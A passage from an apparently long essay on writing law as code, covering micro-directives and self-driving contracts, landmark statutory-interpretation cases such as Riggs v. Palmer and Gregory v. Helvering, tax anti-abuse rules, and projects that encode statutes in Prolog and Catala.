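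### An instruction for every situation

In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), the law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett expect technology to make the choice between rules and standards unnecessary. Lawmakers would enact a general goal, and machines would translate it into a vast catalogue of simple commands, called "micro-directives", covering every scenario. Each person would receive the command that fits their situation. A driver might see "43" on the dashboard, worked out from the traffic and the weather, instead of a sign with a limit of 65 or a duty to drive reasonably. If this worked as they hope, the law would be easy to apply and mistakes would be rare, with no further action by legislatures or judges.

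Casey and Niblett (2017), in *Self-Driving Contracts*, apply the idea to private agreements. In the purest form of such a contract, the parties agree only on the outcome they want and how to divide the gains. Software sets the other terms when the time comes to perform, using data it has gathered since they signed. Car insurers already offer a primitive version, in which a device records how far and how fast a customer drives and the premium changes accordingly. Software could also calculate the rent in a lease that now promises renewal at a "reasonable" price.

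A self-driving contract creates and interprets its own terms but still needs a court to enforce them, whereas a smart contract enforces terms that somebody has already written. A contract that did both would not need a court to interpret or enforce its terms.

Micro-directives are hardcoded only in the sense that a machine might compile the whole catalogue beforehand. If the machine keeps learning, they are not hardcoded at all. The driver knows exactly what to do now, but may not know what the speed limit will be tomorrow or why. A haulage firm planning next year's routes might prefer a cruder limit that stays the same.

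### Gaps that people leave on purpose

Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not provide for everything that might matter. The simplest explanation for these gaps is that clauses cost money to write. If a clause costs $500 in lawyers' time and covers a one-in-a-thousand event that would lead to a $20,000 dispute, it saves $20 on average, so the parties sensibly leave it out. Software that makes clauses cheap to write would close gaps of this kind.

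Parties leave other gaps for reasons unrelated to the cost of drafting. A landlord and tenant may both know that a repair was careless but be unable to prove it to an outsider, so a clause about careless repairs would do little good. Raising a subject can also reveal something a party would rather hide, as when a prospective tenant asks what happens after three months without rent. Or the parties may disagree about an unlikely event and sign anyway, expecting to work it out if it happens.

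Some unclear sentences serve no such purpose. Ma and Wilson (2021) observe in *The Legislative Recipe* that drafters often leave syntax uncertain by accident but meaning uncertain on purpose. They recount how Layman Allen, an early advocate of symbolic logic in legal drafting, found eight possible readings of one provision on when a seller may rescind a sale. Courts tended to adopt only one, because other sections of the statute supported it. Logical notation could remove the other seven with little loss. Replacing "reasonable" with a number, however, may force the parties to settle something they had agreed to leave open.

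Courts fill gaps in contracts partly to stop one side from exploiting them. Suppose a builder has half finished a house when something happens that the contract doesn't cover. Without a court to supply a term, the builder could refuse to go on until the owner paid more. Courts also save people effort, since a standard term spares thousands of parties from having to write one, and those who dislike it can write their own.

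The terms that courts read into contracts sometimes encourage people to share information. In *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case of 1854, a mill stood idle because a carrier was slow to deliver the mill's broken crankshaft to the makers of a new one. The court refused to award the mill its lost profits because the carrier had no reason to foresee them. This gives a customer with an unusual amount at stake a reason to tell the carrier beforehand, and the carrier can then charge more or take more care.

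When the parties to a smart contract leave something out, the gap becomes a term they didn't choose, as with the cupcake buyer who overpays. Casey and Niblett say that self-driving contracts are complete because they specify an action for every contingency, and incomplete because the parties agreed only on broad aims. Such contracts are a good answer to gaps caused by the cost of drafting, but they don't help where the parties disagreed about the aim itself or where no sensor can record the fact that matters.

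*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), by the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, applies this theory to instructions given to AI systems. It compares the reward that designers program into a machine to an incomplete contract. In one example, a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room knocks over a vase in its path because its reward includes no penalty for breaking it. A worker paid by the box would walk around the vase, even though the employment contract doesn't mention vases. The worker knows that the employer would object, and that law and custom supply the missing term.

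Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore urged researchers to build systems that can draw on these outside norms, as people do, since nobody can write a complete list of instructions. Their proposal is a research agenda rather than a tested method. It also conflicts with hardcoding, because the machine would have to interpret its instructions.

### Who states the goal

A machine that derives instructions from a goal needs the goal in a precise form. If its only goal is to minimise road deaths, it will set the speed limit at zero. So someone has to say how much travel time a life is worth. Suppose raising the limit in a city from 20 to 30 miles an hour would save drivers 100,000 hours a year and cause one extra death every ten years. If lawmakers value a life at $10 million, the extra deaths cost $1 million a year. The machine will then choose 30 only if lawmakers value an hour of driving at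 more than $10.

Legislators today can vote for a speed limit of 30 without agreeing on any of these figures. One may care about commuters, another about shops, and a third may only want to end the debate. Micro-directives would require them to agree on the weights first, so some laws might never pass. Lawmakers would still face Hart's indeterminacy of aim, but they would have to resolve it before any case arose. They could avoid stating a goal by having the machine imitate past judicial decisions, but it would copy any bias the judges shared, and it would have fewer new decisions to learn from as it replaced them.

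When a computer enforces a law whose meaning lawmakers left open, the programmers decide what it means. Jespersen, de Almeida Borges and colleagues (2018, *When logic lays down the law*) found this problem in European Union rules on rest for lorry and bus drivers, which computers enforce using recorded driving times. The regulation defines a week as running from Monday to Sunday, but also seems to need the ordinary sense of any 168 consecutive hours, and a program must use one or the other. The researchers want legislators to write such laws with mathematical precision, and discuss making the algorithm itself the official law. They limit the proposal to well-defined, largely quantitative fields.

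This is probably the best practical argument for hardcoding in those fields. Somebody is already fixing the law's meaning in advance, and a legislature can do it publicly. But precision alone would not guarantee a sensible rule. Under the same regulation, drivers who take a shortened weekly rest must make up the time before the end of the third week afterwards. The wording sets no earliest date, so extra rest taken three years before would count, even though people can't store sleep. A formal check might flag the missing date, but a person has to recognise it as a mistake.

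In private contracts, whoever supplies the software may set the goal. Casey and Niblett see choosing and regulating these suppliers as the central challenge for the law. They consider the parties themselves, independent firms and the state as possible suppliers. An insurer that writes its own pricing program has an interest in the result. If the contract promises a premium that "fairly reflects risk", the insurer's engineers will decide what that means, and the driver will probably see only the new price.

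## What judges do when the words and the purpose diverge

Judges have long had to decide whether to follow a law's wording when it conflicts with the law's purpose. Their decisions bear on the claim that code can apply a rule well without an interpreter, because code always applies the wording its programmers chose. If judges rarely depart from the wording, it matters little that code can't.

### A murderer's inheritance

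In 1880 Francis Palmer, a New York farmer, made a will leaving small gifts to his two daughters and most of his estate to his grandson Elmer. Two years later Elmer, then sixteen, poisoned his grandfather, fearing that he would change the will. A jury convicted Elmer of murder. The will was formally valid, and New York's statutes on wills made no exception for an heir who murdered the person who made the will. A program that checked only for a signature, witnesses and any later will would have given Elmer his inheritance.

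The daughters sued and at first lost. In the New York Supreme Court's *Preston v. Palmer* (1887), the judges suggested that lawmakers might want to bar murderers from inheriting, but said a court could not add the bar for them. New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, reversed the decision by five votes to two.

In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), Judge Earl, writing for the majority, conceded that the statutes, read literally, gave the property to the murderer. He refused to read them that way for two reasons. The first was that the lawmakers would certainly have excluded Elmer if they had thought of such a case. The second was an old common law maxim that nobody may profit from their own wrong, which Earl thought controlled every statute and contract. This maxim is an outside principle, unrelated to the purpose of the law of wills, like saving the life of the person who collapsed in the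 park. A programmer would have to attach it to every rule in the legal system.

Judge Gray dissented. He thought the legislature had laid down exactly how people make and revoke wills, and that the court was writing a new will for a dead man and punishing Elmer a second time. Some of the evidence about the lawmakers' intentions could support either side. New York's lawmakers knew that France's civil code expressly barred murderers from inheriting, but they enacted nothing similar. Earl inferred that they trusted the maxim to prevent such inheritances, though Gray's side could have inferred that they had decided against a bar.

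*Riggs v. Palmer* is now a standard part of American legal education, but the Historical Society of the New York Courts reports that most American courts initially rejected it because they worried about judges overreaching. So the case is good evidence that clear wording can give a result almost nobody wants, but weaker evidence that judges agree on what to do about it.

Most American states now have statutes that bar killers from inheriting from their victims, and a program could include that rule too. But someone would still have to decide whether it applies to a driver who carelessly kills a parent in a crash, or a wife who kills a violent husband. Britain's Forfeiture Act 1982 lets a court relax the bar where justice requires it, except for murderers.

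### A rector and some fish

In 1885 the US Congress made it illegal to help a foreigner immigrate under a contract to perform "labor or service of any kind". Two years later Holy Trinity Church in New York hired an English clergyman, E. Walpole Warren, as its rector, and the government sued for the penalty. In *Church of the Holy Trinity v. United States* (1892), Justice Brewer admitted that the contract was "within the letter" of the law. The Act exempted actors, lecturers and singers, among others, but not ministers. The Supreme Court still ruled for the church, holding that the contract was outside the spirit of the Act, so the Act did not apply to it.

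Brewer's best evidence was a Senate committee report. The committee would have preferred the words "manual labor", but it left the bill unchanged because it wanted a vote before the session ended and expected courts to read it that way anyway. Legislators could not leave a known flaw for courts to fix if they knew that a program would apply their words.

The opinion also shows why textualists distrust this method. Brewer argued at length that no American law could be aimed at religion, citing documents as far back as Columbus's commission from Ferdinand and Isabella. Those documents are better evidence of Brewer's own views than of the purpose of the 1885 Act. The purpose he enforced was not admirable either. The House committee had described the foreign labourers with open contempt, and the ruling exempted a clergyman while leaving the ban on them in place.

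*Yates v. United States* (2015) divided the Supreme Court much more closely. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, Congress made it a crime to destroy "any record, document, or tangible object" in order to obstruct a federal investigation. John Yates, the captain of a fishing boat, told a crew member to throw undersized grouper overboard after an inspector found them in his catch. The government argued that a fish is an object one can touch. Yates argued that "tangible object" meant something like a hard drive, because the phrase appeared beside "record" and "document" in a law against financial fraud.

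Yates won by five votes to four. According to JD Supra, a legal news service, the lead opinion held that dictionary definitions did not settle the matter and relied partly on the law's aim of fighting financial fraud. Willamette Law Online's *Yates v. United States* (2015) reports that only four justices joined that opinion. The fifth, Samuel Alito, observed that it is hard to make a false entry in a fish and agreed with the result on narrower grounds.

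Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, thought a fish was plainly a tangible object, although she also considered the law too broad. She pointed out that a killer who hides the victim's body is no less culpable than one who burns the victim's diary. This is a serious objection, because the justices had to choose a purpose before they could interpret the law to serve it. The literal reading covers too much if the purpose was to fight financial fraud, but the majority's reading covers too little if it was to protect evidence.

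The US Supreme Court interpreted another section of the same Act in *Fischer v. United States* (2024), a case about the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. One clause punishes tampering with documents, and the next punishes anyone who "otherwise" obstructs an official proceeding. The Court considered whether the second clause covered every other kind of obstruction or only filled gaps in the first, and it chose a narrow reading. The justices divided over the meaning of "otherwise", which looks to a programmer like a simple `else`.

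### When the wording prevailed

Courts also follow the words when they lead to a result the drafters did not expect. Clayton County in Georgia fired Gerald Bostock, a child-welfare worker, after he joined a gay softball league. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids an employer to fire someone "because of" that person's sex, and hardly anyone in 1964 thought this protected gay or transgender workers. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for a six-justice majority that the Act does protect them, regardless of what the drafters expected. He reasoned that an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men, but would keep a woman who is attracted to men, has fired the man because of his sex.

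The majority's test looks easy to program:

```
def because_of_sex(worker):
    other = copy(worker)
    other.sex = opposite(worker.sex)
    return fired(worker) and not fired(other)
```

The programmer still has to decide what to copy. If `other` is a woman who is attracted to men, she keeps her job and the function returns true. If `other` is a woman who is attracted to her own sex, the employer fires her too and the function returns false. Alito, who dissented, argued for something close to the second comparison. He and Gorsuch both claimed to follow the ordinary meaning of the same words.

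*Bostock* is a victory for textualism, but it gives little support to hardcoding. Programmers who encoded the Act in 1964 would probably have built in the expectations of that time, and reaching a different result from the same words required a later reader. The ruling serves the drafters' purpose if they aimed to stop sex from affecting who keeps a job, and conflicts with it only if that purpose is described more narrowly.

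The wording and the purpose diverged more in *Stanley v. City of Sanford* (2025). Karyn Stanley joined a Florida city's fire department in 1999, when the city subsidised health insurance until age 65 for firefighters who retired because of a disability. It later cut the subsidy to two years for them, but kept the longer one for people who retired after 25 years of service. Stanley developed Parkinson's disease, retired in 2018 and sued for disability discrimination. The Americans with Disabilities Act protects a "qualified individual", defined as someone who can do the job she "holds or desires".

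Gorsuch, again writing for the majority, relied on the present tense of these verbs. A retired firefighter neither holds the job nor wants it, so the Act did not protect her. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, arguing that Congress meant to protect the benefits disabled workers earn and that the Court had removed this protection when they need it most. She also criticised the majority's method, which she called "pure textualism". A program that tested `holds_job or desires_job` would have produced the same result as the majority. A textualist can fairly reply that a statute's limits are part of the compromise legislators reached, and that Congress can extend the definition to retirees if it wants to.

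### Legislatures that tell judges to read for purpose

American judges argue about how to interpret statutes partly because Congress has never prescribed a method. In Australia, by contrast, section 15AA of the Acts Interpretation Act tells courts to prefer the interpretation that "would best achieve the purpose or object of the Act", whether or not the Act states that purpose. Parliament added the section in 1981, after the High Court had read tax statutes so literally that avoidance schemes flourished. The original version told courts to prefer a reading that promoted the purpose over one that did not. Parliament strengthened it in 2011, and judges must now look for the reading that serves the purpose best.

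The section governs how a judge chooses between meanings the words can bear, and does not let the judge rewrite the words. It might have helped Yates, since "tangible object" can bear a narrow meaning, but it is harder to see how a court could have used it to disinherit Elmer Palmer. New Zealand similarly requires courts to find a statute's meaning from its text and in the light of its purpose and context.

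In these countries, anyone who hardcodes a statute has to show that the code serves the statute's purpose as well as matching its words. If a court later finds another reading that serves the purpose better, the code is legally wrong, even if every line follows the dictionary meaning of the words. The legislature could exempt a coded statute from the general rule, but it would have to do so deliberately.

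### Tax avoidance as a history of exploits

Tax avoiders deliberately look for differences between a law's wording and its purpose, which most people encounter only by accident. Their cases are therefore the closest thing in older law to smart-contract exploits. The best-known American example is the Supreme Court's *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935).

Evelyn Gregory owned all of a company that held 1,000 valuable shares in another firm, Monitor. She wanted to sell those shares and keep the money. If her company had simply handed them to her, she would have owed tax on a dividend. But the tax statute exempted shares distributed in a corporate "reorganization", which it defined to include a transfer of assets from one corporation to another if the first corporation or its owners controlled the second immediately afterwards. In code:

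```
def is_reorganization(t):
    return (is_corporation(t.giver)
            and is_corporation(t.receiver)
            and controls(t.giver, t.receiver)
            or controls(t.giver.owners, t.receiver))
```

Even this short function has a bug. Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so the last line can make the result true when neither party is a corporation. Brackets around the two tests of control would fix this, but Gregory's transaction would still have passed.

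She set up a new corporation on 18 September 1928. Three days later her old company transferred the Monitor shares to it, and the new corporation issued all its stock to her. On 24 September she dissolved it and received the Monitor shares, which she sold for $133,333.33. She reported a capital gain of $76,007.88, on which she would have owed much less tax than on a dividend.

The Board of Tax Appeals accepted this because the transaction met every element of the definition. The Second Circuit disagreed in *Helvering v. Gregory* (1934). The judges accepted that a more detailed statute leaves less room for interpretation, but held that a transaction could satisfy the dictionary definition of each term and still not be what Congress meant to cover. The Supreme Court agreed. It said Gregory had a legal right to try to pay less tax, but objected that the new corporation had no business to reorganise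 and existed only to pass on the shares.

Also in 1935, Britain's highest court took the opposite approach, allowing the Duke of Westminster to cut his tax bill by paying his gardener under a formal deed instead of as wages. British courts later became less tolerant of artificial schemes, and in 2013 Parliament enacted a general anti-abuse rule that applies on top of the detailed tax rules.

The British rule has two tests. The first is whether it is reasonable to conclude that a tax advantage was a main purpose of the arrangement. The second is whether the arrangement was "abusive", meaning that it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" in relation to the relevant tax provisions. Relevant factors include whether the results fit the provisions' principles and policy, whether the steps were contrived or abnormal, and whether the taxpayer intended to exploit a shortcoming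 in the rules. If both tests are met, the tax authority can cancel the advantage by making "just and reasonable" adjustments.

The double use of "reasonable" protects taxpayers because the authority must show that nobody could reasonably regard the scheme as reasonable. Convincing a judge that it was unreasonable is not enough. The authority must also consult an independent panel before acting, and a court must take the panel's opinion into account. Someone who moves savings into a tax-free account passes the test easily, because Parliament created the account to encourage saving. A company that exists for six days and does no business probably would not pass.

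Parliament thus used a standard to counter literal compliance, after decades of trying to close loopholes with more rules. Each new rule had given advisers more wording to work around. The standard makes the law somewhat less certain, since a taxpayer can satisfy every detailed rule and still owe the tax. It stops people from exploiting gaps in the rules, but doesn't help a taxpayer whom a rule catches by accident.

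### How often judges rely on purpose

Krishnakumar (2026), in *Practical Consequences in Statutory Interpretation*, provides the most detailed recent count of how often the US Supreme Court reasons this way. She and her research assistants read the 1,358 opinions in all 667 cases between January 2006 and June 2022 in which the Court interpreted a statute, and recorded which kinds of argument each opinion relied on. Purpose appeared in 23.5% of the opinions, the plain meaning of the text in 38.3%, and arguments about the practical consequences of a reading in 37.2%.

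The rates for individual justices show where textualists differ from their colleagues, and where they don't:

| Justice | Opinions | Plain meaning | Purpose | Practical consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas (textualist) | 202 | 46.5% | 9.4% | 21.8% |
| Scalia (textualist) | 127 | 48.8% | 10.2% | 28.3% |
| Gorsuch (textualist) | 49 | 44.9% | 14.3% | 44.9% |
| Alito (leans textualist) | 151 | 41.1% | 19.2% | 45.0% |
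| Kagan | 76 | 47.4% | 42.1% | 38.2% |
| Breyer | 159 | 22.0% | 40.3% | 49.7% |

Textualists rarely cite purpose by name, but Gorsuch and Alito appealed to consequences more often than Kagan did. Sometimes an appeal to consequences is nearly the same as an appeal to purpose, because it implies that Congress can't have wanted the result. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had taken money to search a licence-plate database, and the government argued that using a computer for a forbidden reason was a federal crime. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, a textualist, rejected this mainly on the wording, but added that it would make criminals of millions of people, such as employees who read the news on a work computer.

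But not every argument from consequences is an argument about purpose. In about a fifth of the opinions that argued from consequences, judges worried that a reading would be hard for courts or officials to apply, a reason for clear rules that Scalia would have liked. In another fifth, they said that a reading led to absurd or odd results. In only about a tenth did they argue directly that a reading would undermine the statute's purpose.

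The figures also do not show how often these arguments changed a result. In half of the 190 opinions that cited both plain meaning and consequences, the justices reached their reading mainly from the text and used the consequences to support it. They did the reverse in only 16. This fits Schauer's account of American judges, who look briefly beyond the rule, usually without changing the result. A hardcoded rule would give the same answer in those cases, but without that check. Krishnakumar cautions that opinions record how justices publicly justify a decision, which may not be why they made it.

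Judges rely on purpose less than they used to. James Brudney and Lawrence Baum examined 660 Supreme Court decisions on labour and employment law, according to Jotwell, a site where law professors review new scholarship. The share of majority opinions citing purpose fell from 84.5% in 1969–1976 to 45.8% in 2014–2023, while the share citing dictionaries rose from 1.0% to 30.6%. The 45.8% is well above the 27.1% that Krishnakumar found for majority opinions. The two studies cover different fields of law and partly different years, and may not count references to purpose in the same way, so the downward trend is more reliable than either percentage.

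Neither method seems to keep politics out of judges' decisions. Krishnakumar found that 77% of Thomas's opinions that relied on consequences favoured the conservative side, and 67% of Breyer's favoured the liberal one. Brudney and Baum found no evidence that relying on ordinary meaning led justices to decide against their own preferences. A defender of hardcoding could argue that if judges reach results they like by either method, there is some reason to fix the answer before anyone knows who the parties will be.

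### The cases that never reach a court

Krishnakumar's 667 cases come to about 40 a year. The Supreme Court picks nearly all its cases, often because lower courts have disagreed about the law, and Eskridge, Slocum and Tobia (2023), in *Textualism’s Defining Moment*, note that hard cases dominate its docket. A dispute with an obvious answer seldom gets that far, since the side that expects to lose has little reason to pay for an appeal. These counts therefore don't show that a quarter of all applications of law depend on purpose. The share is surely much lower among ordinary tax bills and parking fines, but it can't be estimated from reported appeals.

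They also miss cases in which a rule misfired and nobody appealed. Fuller's sleeping passenger would probably have paid the five-dollar fine rather than appeal. More often, perhaps, an official prevents the misfire. A police officer sees the man asleep upright on the bench and walks on, or a prosecutor reads a file about fish and decides not to bring charges. These decisions depend on purpose as much as the decision in *Riggs* did, but they produce no judgment for a researcher to count.

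## Statutes that have been written as programs

Governments already use programs for most of the routine tax bills and benefit payments that never reach a court. Researchers have also spent more than forty years translating statutes into code, provision by provision, to find out how much of a statute a program can contain. Their work is the best evidence on whether people can express legal rules in code. It is also evidence on whether programs can apply those rules, because the translators had to notice every point where the program needed an answer from a person.

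### A citizenship law in 500 rules

In July and August 1983 Fariba Sadri, a student at Imperial College London, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logic, without a lawyer's help. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes the result. The team chose the Act partly because it was largely self-contained and so new that courts had not yet interpreted it.

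The team used Prolog, a programming language in which each rule consists of a conclusion and the conditions for reaching it. The Act's first provision makes a child born in the United Kingdom a citizen if the father or mother is a citizen or has settled there. Slightly simplified, the rule is:

```
citizen(Child) if
    born_in_uk(Child, Date) and
    Date >= commencement and
    parent(P, Child) and
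    (citizen_on(P, Date) or settled_on(P, Date))
```

To find out whether Peter is a citizen, the system starts from the conclusion that he is and tries to establish each condition for it. It may use another rule, such as the Act's definition of "settled", or look up a stored fact. If it has neither, it asks the user. If Peter's citizenship depends on his father's, the system asks when and where his father was born. Afterwards the user can ask for the chain of rules behind the answer and compare it with the Act.

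The Act also contains phrases it never defines, such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English". Sergot and colleagues found that these come up only after the program has replaced every defined term with its definition. They assumed that the vague condition holds and attached it to the answer, so an answer might be that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. They considered adding rules of thumb drawn from past decisions but left them out because such rules would not cover every case.

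The programmers treated official discretion in much the same way. One clause lets the Secretary of State read "twelve months" as "six years" in special circumstances. They wrote a second rule for this, with the extra condition that the minister has decided to do so. The program shows where the minister's decision matters, but the minister still has to make it. The design is sensible but falls short of hardcoding, because someone must judge Peter's character before anyone knows whether he is a citizen.

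### The abandoned baby

A provision about newborn babies found abandoned in the United Kingdom caused more trouble. The Act treats such a baby as born there to a qualifying parent, "unless the contrary is shown". Prolog normally handles "not" by negation as failure, which treats a statement as false if the program cannot prove it. This works well for exceptions, since a general rule should apply to a person unless someone can show that an exception covers them.

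It fails for the baby because nobody knows who the parents are, so the program cannot prove that either of them qualifies. The program therefore treats the baby as not born to a qualifying parent, counts this as showing the contrary, and withholds citizenship. The provision is meant to give citizenship to such children. Sergot and colleagues saw the problem and changed the rule so that the program checks the parents' status only once someone has identified them both.

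The faulty version was a fairly natural translation of the words, but the programmers rejected it because they understood what the provision was for. They applied Hart's and Fuller's point about purpose while writing the code, before any case arose.

The corrected rule is defeasible, meaning that it holds unless an exception applies and that later information can overturn its conclusion. Suppose the parents turn up and neither was a citizen or had settled in the country. Under the rule, the child is no longer a citizen. Sergot and colleagues noticed that the Act does not provide for this case and thought the drafters had probably not foreseen it. If the child is by then ten years old and has a British passport, a court would surely want to consider whether the child should lose citizenship, whereas a program would change its answer as soon as a clerk entered the parents' details.

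The team also had to rewrite earlier rules when it reached later sections of the Act. Under one section a man counted as the father only of his legitimate children, but under another his later marriage to the mother could make a child legitimate. The team therefore had to make "parent" a relation that can change over time. Sergot and colleagues admitted that they worked by trial and error, which programmers normally consider bad practice, but argued that this was unavoidable. Programmers can prove that a program meets its specification, but here the logical rules were the specification, and nobody can prove that they match a text in English.

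By December 1983 about 150 of the rules were running on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory, and the team estimated that the complete Act would need about 500. The team never meant to build a working service, and tested the program on only a limited number of real and imaginary people. When they showed it to Home Office officials who had helped draft the Act, one suggestion was that such a program could help drafters test a law before it came into force. That use avoids most of the objections to hardcoding, because drafters would use the program only for advice on the text.

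### Leith's objection

Philip Leith, who trained in computer science and then moved to a law school, published a fierce attack on this kind of work in 1986 and restated it in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (Leith, 2010). He mainly argues that the law has no agreed core to encode. Lawyers work out what a provision means by arguing against each other, so its meaning keeps changing with the dispute while the encoded version stays fixed. He ridicules the idea of two litigants showing a judge rival printouts.

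Leith and a colleague, John Morison, had also interviewed barristers. The barristers valued knowledge of procedure more than knowledge of the rules, and worried more about whether the client was lying. One, who worked on alcohol licensing, said that courts had defined every word of the licensing statute, because breweries had enough money at stake to argue about each one.

This is a good objection to the grander promises of the 1980s, when a British government programme spent £200 million on computing research and some of its supporters expected computer programs to replace legal advice. It is weaker against Sergot and colleagues, who wrote that they were not trying to simulate legal reasoning and wanted only to apply rules mechanically to individual cases. Leith also went too far in denying that legal expert systems had any success, at least if tax software counts as one. *Implementing Computational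 Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Wiles, 2026) calls tax software the field's clearest success so far.

Still, the licensing barrister's remark should worry anyone who wants to hardcode a seemingly clear statute. Its wording may seem clear only because nobody has yet had a reason to pay for an argument about it. The British Nationality Act was so new in 1983 that it had no case law, which made it easier to encode but left its wording untested.

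Robert Kowalski, who led the Imperial College group, conceded in 2001 that logic programming had not lived up to its most ambitious promises, but he kept working on its legal uses. *Logical English for Legal Applications*, which he wrote with Dávila and Calejo, presents a language whose sentences look like ordinary English and run as a logic program.

### General rules and their exceptions

Statutes usually give the general rule first and the exceptions afterwards, sometimes many pages later. A program normally tests for the exceptions first and applies the general rule to whatever remains. A programmer therefore has to rearrange the statute, so when the legislature amends a paragraph, the corresponding code may be hard to find.

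*Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) introduced a programming language that lets code follow the order of the statute. The language is based on default logic, in which a rule consists of a condition, a list of exceptions and a conclusion. If the condition holds and nothing known triggers an exception, the conclusion follows. A refinement, prioritised default logic, also ranks the rules to settle which prevails when several apply.

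Writing a statute as a program forces programmers to be clearer than drafters often are. Ma and Wilson recount a puzzle about the word "unless" that Layman Allen found in an American patent statute. The sentence "You may park here unless it is Sunday" shows the same problem. It allows parking on Monday, but it could either forbid parking on Sunday or leave Sunday to some other rule. In Catala, the programmer has to write down what happens when the exception applies.

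Merigoux and colleagues use section 121 of the US tax code as their main example. People who sell their home can leave up to $250,000 of the profit out of their taxable income if they owned it and used it as their principal residence for at least two of the previous five years. Later paragraphs then change the limit. In simplified form:

```
limit = 250,000

exception: joint return; either spouse meets the ownership test;
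           both meet the residence test; neither has used
           the relief on another sale in the last two years
    limit = 500,000

exception: any other joint return
    limit = sum of the limits each spouse would have if unmarried

exception: surviving spouse sells within two years of the death,
           and the couple passed the first exception's tests
           just before it
    limit = 500,000
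```

Suppose the profit is $600,000. If no other tax rule affects the sale, the results are:

| Who sells | Limit | Taxable profit |
|---|---|---|
| A single person who passes both tests | $250,000 | $350,000 |
| A couple who both lived there long enough | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| A couple, only one of whom lived there long enough | $250,000 | $350,000 |
| A widow, 18 months after her husband's death | $500,000 | $100,000 |
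| A widow, 30 months after her husband's death | $250,000 | $350,000 |

The widow's case is the hardest to program, because the code has to apply the test for couples as of a date when her husband was alive. Catala can do this. The code for each paragraph of the statute is written next to that paragraph.

Catala also has a safeguard that the late-fee and cupcake programs lack. If exactly one exception supplies a value, the program uses it, and if none does, it applies the general rule. But if two exceptions supply values at once, it reports a conflict instead of picking one, and if no rule applies, it reports a gap. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) interprets a conflict as an ambiguity in the statute that a person needs to resolve. A well-designed language can therefore detect doubts that show up as contradictions or omissions in the rules, so the claim that a program always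 answers without any sign of doubt is too strong.

The program can't detect when the rules produce a bad result. If the widow's buyer is ready to complete the purchase on the last permitted day, but the bank's computers fail and the sale goes through a day late, her limit falls by $250,000. The program reports no conflict because exactly one rule applies.

The inputs also need interpretation. A doctor may spend four nights a week in a city flat and three at a house in the country, where her children go to school. The program takes as input the periods in which she used each property as her principal residence, so someone must first decide which property qualifies. The programmer also had to decide how many days make two years, because Catala measured durations in days when Merigoux and colleagues published.

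### Lawyers and programmers at one desk

Merigoux and colleagues designed Catala's notation with lawyers, who found long keywords easier to read than the compact symbols many programmers like. According to Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne University's *Interview with Denis Merigoux and Liane Huttner on the CATALA project*, a lawyer and a computer scientist lead the project. The lawyers know how to navigate the statute, and the programmers ask about cases it doesn't seem to cover. Merigoux and colleagues report that these conversations improved understanding of what the legislature had intended.

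That is a strong practical argument for writing statutes as code, but it doesn't show that interpretation is unnecessary. Lawyers and programmers interpreted the text together, in more detail than a court would have time for, and recorded their conclusions, but other lawyers and programmers might have reached different ones.

While encoding the rules on French family benefits, Merigoux and colleagues found a bug in the program the state used to calculate the benefits. According to Heydari and Leowald, the official program did not follow the legislature's intention on some fine distinctions. The families affected had little chance of finding the bug themselves, though one bug does not show how common such errors are. Errors were obvious in France's military payroll, which had to handle 174 different bonuses and supplements. After its software failed, one payment came to three cents.

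Merigoux and colleagues also used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that the main steps of Catala's compiler are correct. A compiler translates code into a form that a computer can run, so the proof rules out certain errors in that translation. It does not cover the step from the statute to the code. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, records the claim on Catala's website that the language aims at "semantic equivalence with the law itself". Proving that equivalence would require a formal version of the law to compare with the code, but the Catala program is itself supposed to be the formal version. The specification gap between what the code requires and what the legislature wanted therefore remains, and only readers who understand the statute can check for it.

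### What governments use

Grimmelmann notes that the French tax code runs to about 3,500 pages. Since 1990, the tax authority has calculated income tax with a program written in M, the authority's own programming language. Merigoux and others worked out how the program functioned and found about 80,000 lines of M and 6,000 lines of C. They then built Mlang, a modern replacement for the software that translates M. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* reports that Mlang passed the authority's private tests and that the authority was officially moving its production system to it.

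This is the most important official use of the research so far, but it is mainly a success for software maintenance. The tests check that the new system calculates the tax the authority expects. If the authority misread a provision in 1995 and wrote its tests accordingly, Mlang will reproduce the mistake. Catala can expose such mistakes because its users start again from the statute. But it is further from routine use, and OCaml's *package catala*, the page for version 1.1.0, still describes it as a research project. Other French agencies depend on much larger and older programs, including nearly seven million lines of code for social benefits in COBOL, a language from 1959.

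Several governments have tried a more ambitious approach called "rules as code", in which officials write a coded version of a rule alongside the official text. In 2018 a New Zealand team tried it on parts of the law on holidays and local property tax rebates. New South Wales published a 2020 regulation on raffles, bingo and similar games as both text and code. In 2025 the US tax agency released the code of Direct File, its free tax-filing service, but it withdrew the service before the 2026 filing season. In all three places the written text remained the law, so a citizen who disagreed with the code could still rely on the statute.

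Wiles, writing in 2026, asks why computational law is still not mainstream after decades of research. His answer is partly that the problem is hard and partly money. European privacy law and the financial regulation that followed the 2008 crisis both made compliance expensive, and companies then paid for tools to automate it. These tools mostly help a firm check whether it is obeying a rule, which is a more modest job than deciding cases.

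### Programs that represent purpose

None of these programs contains the purpose of a rule. In 1993 Donald Berman, a law professor, and Carole Hafner, a computer scientist, criticised a similar omission in programs that reasoned from precedents by counting or comparing the features a new case shared with old ones. They objected that a lawyer also knows why a feature matters. Without that knowledge, a program has no good way to choose between two precedents that resemble the new case in different ways.

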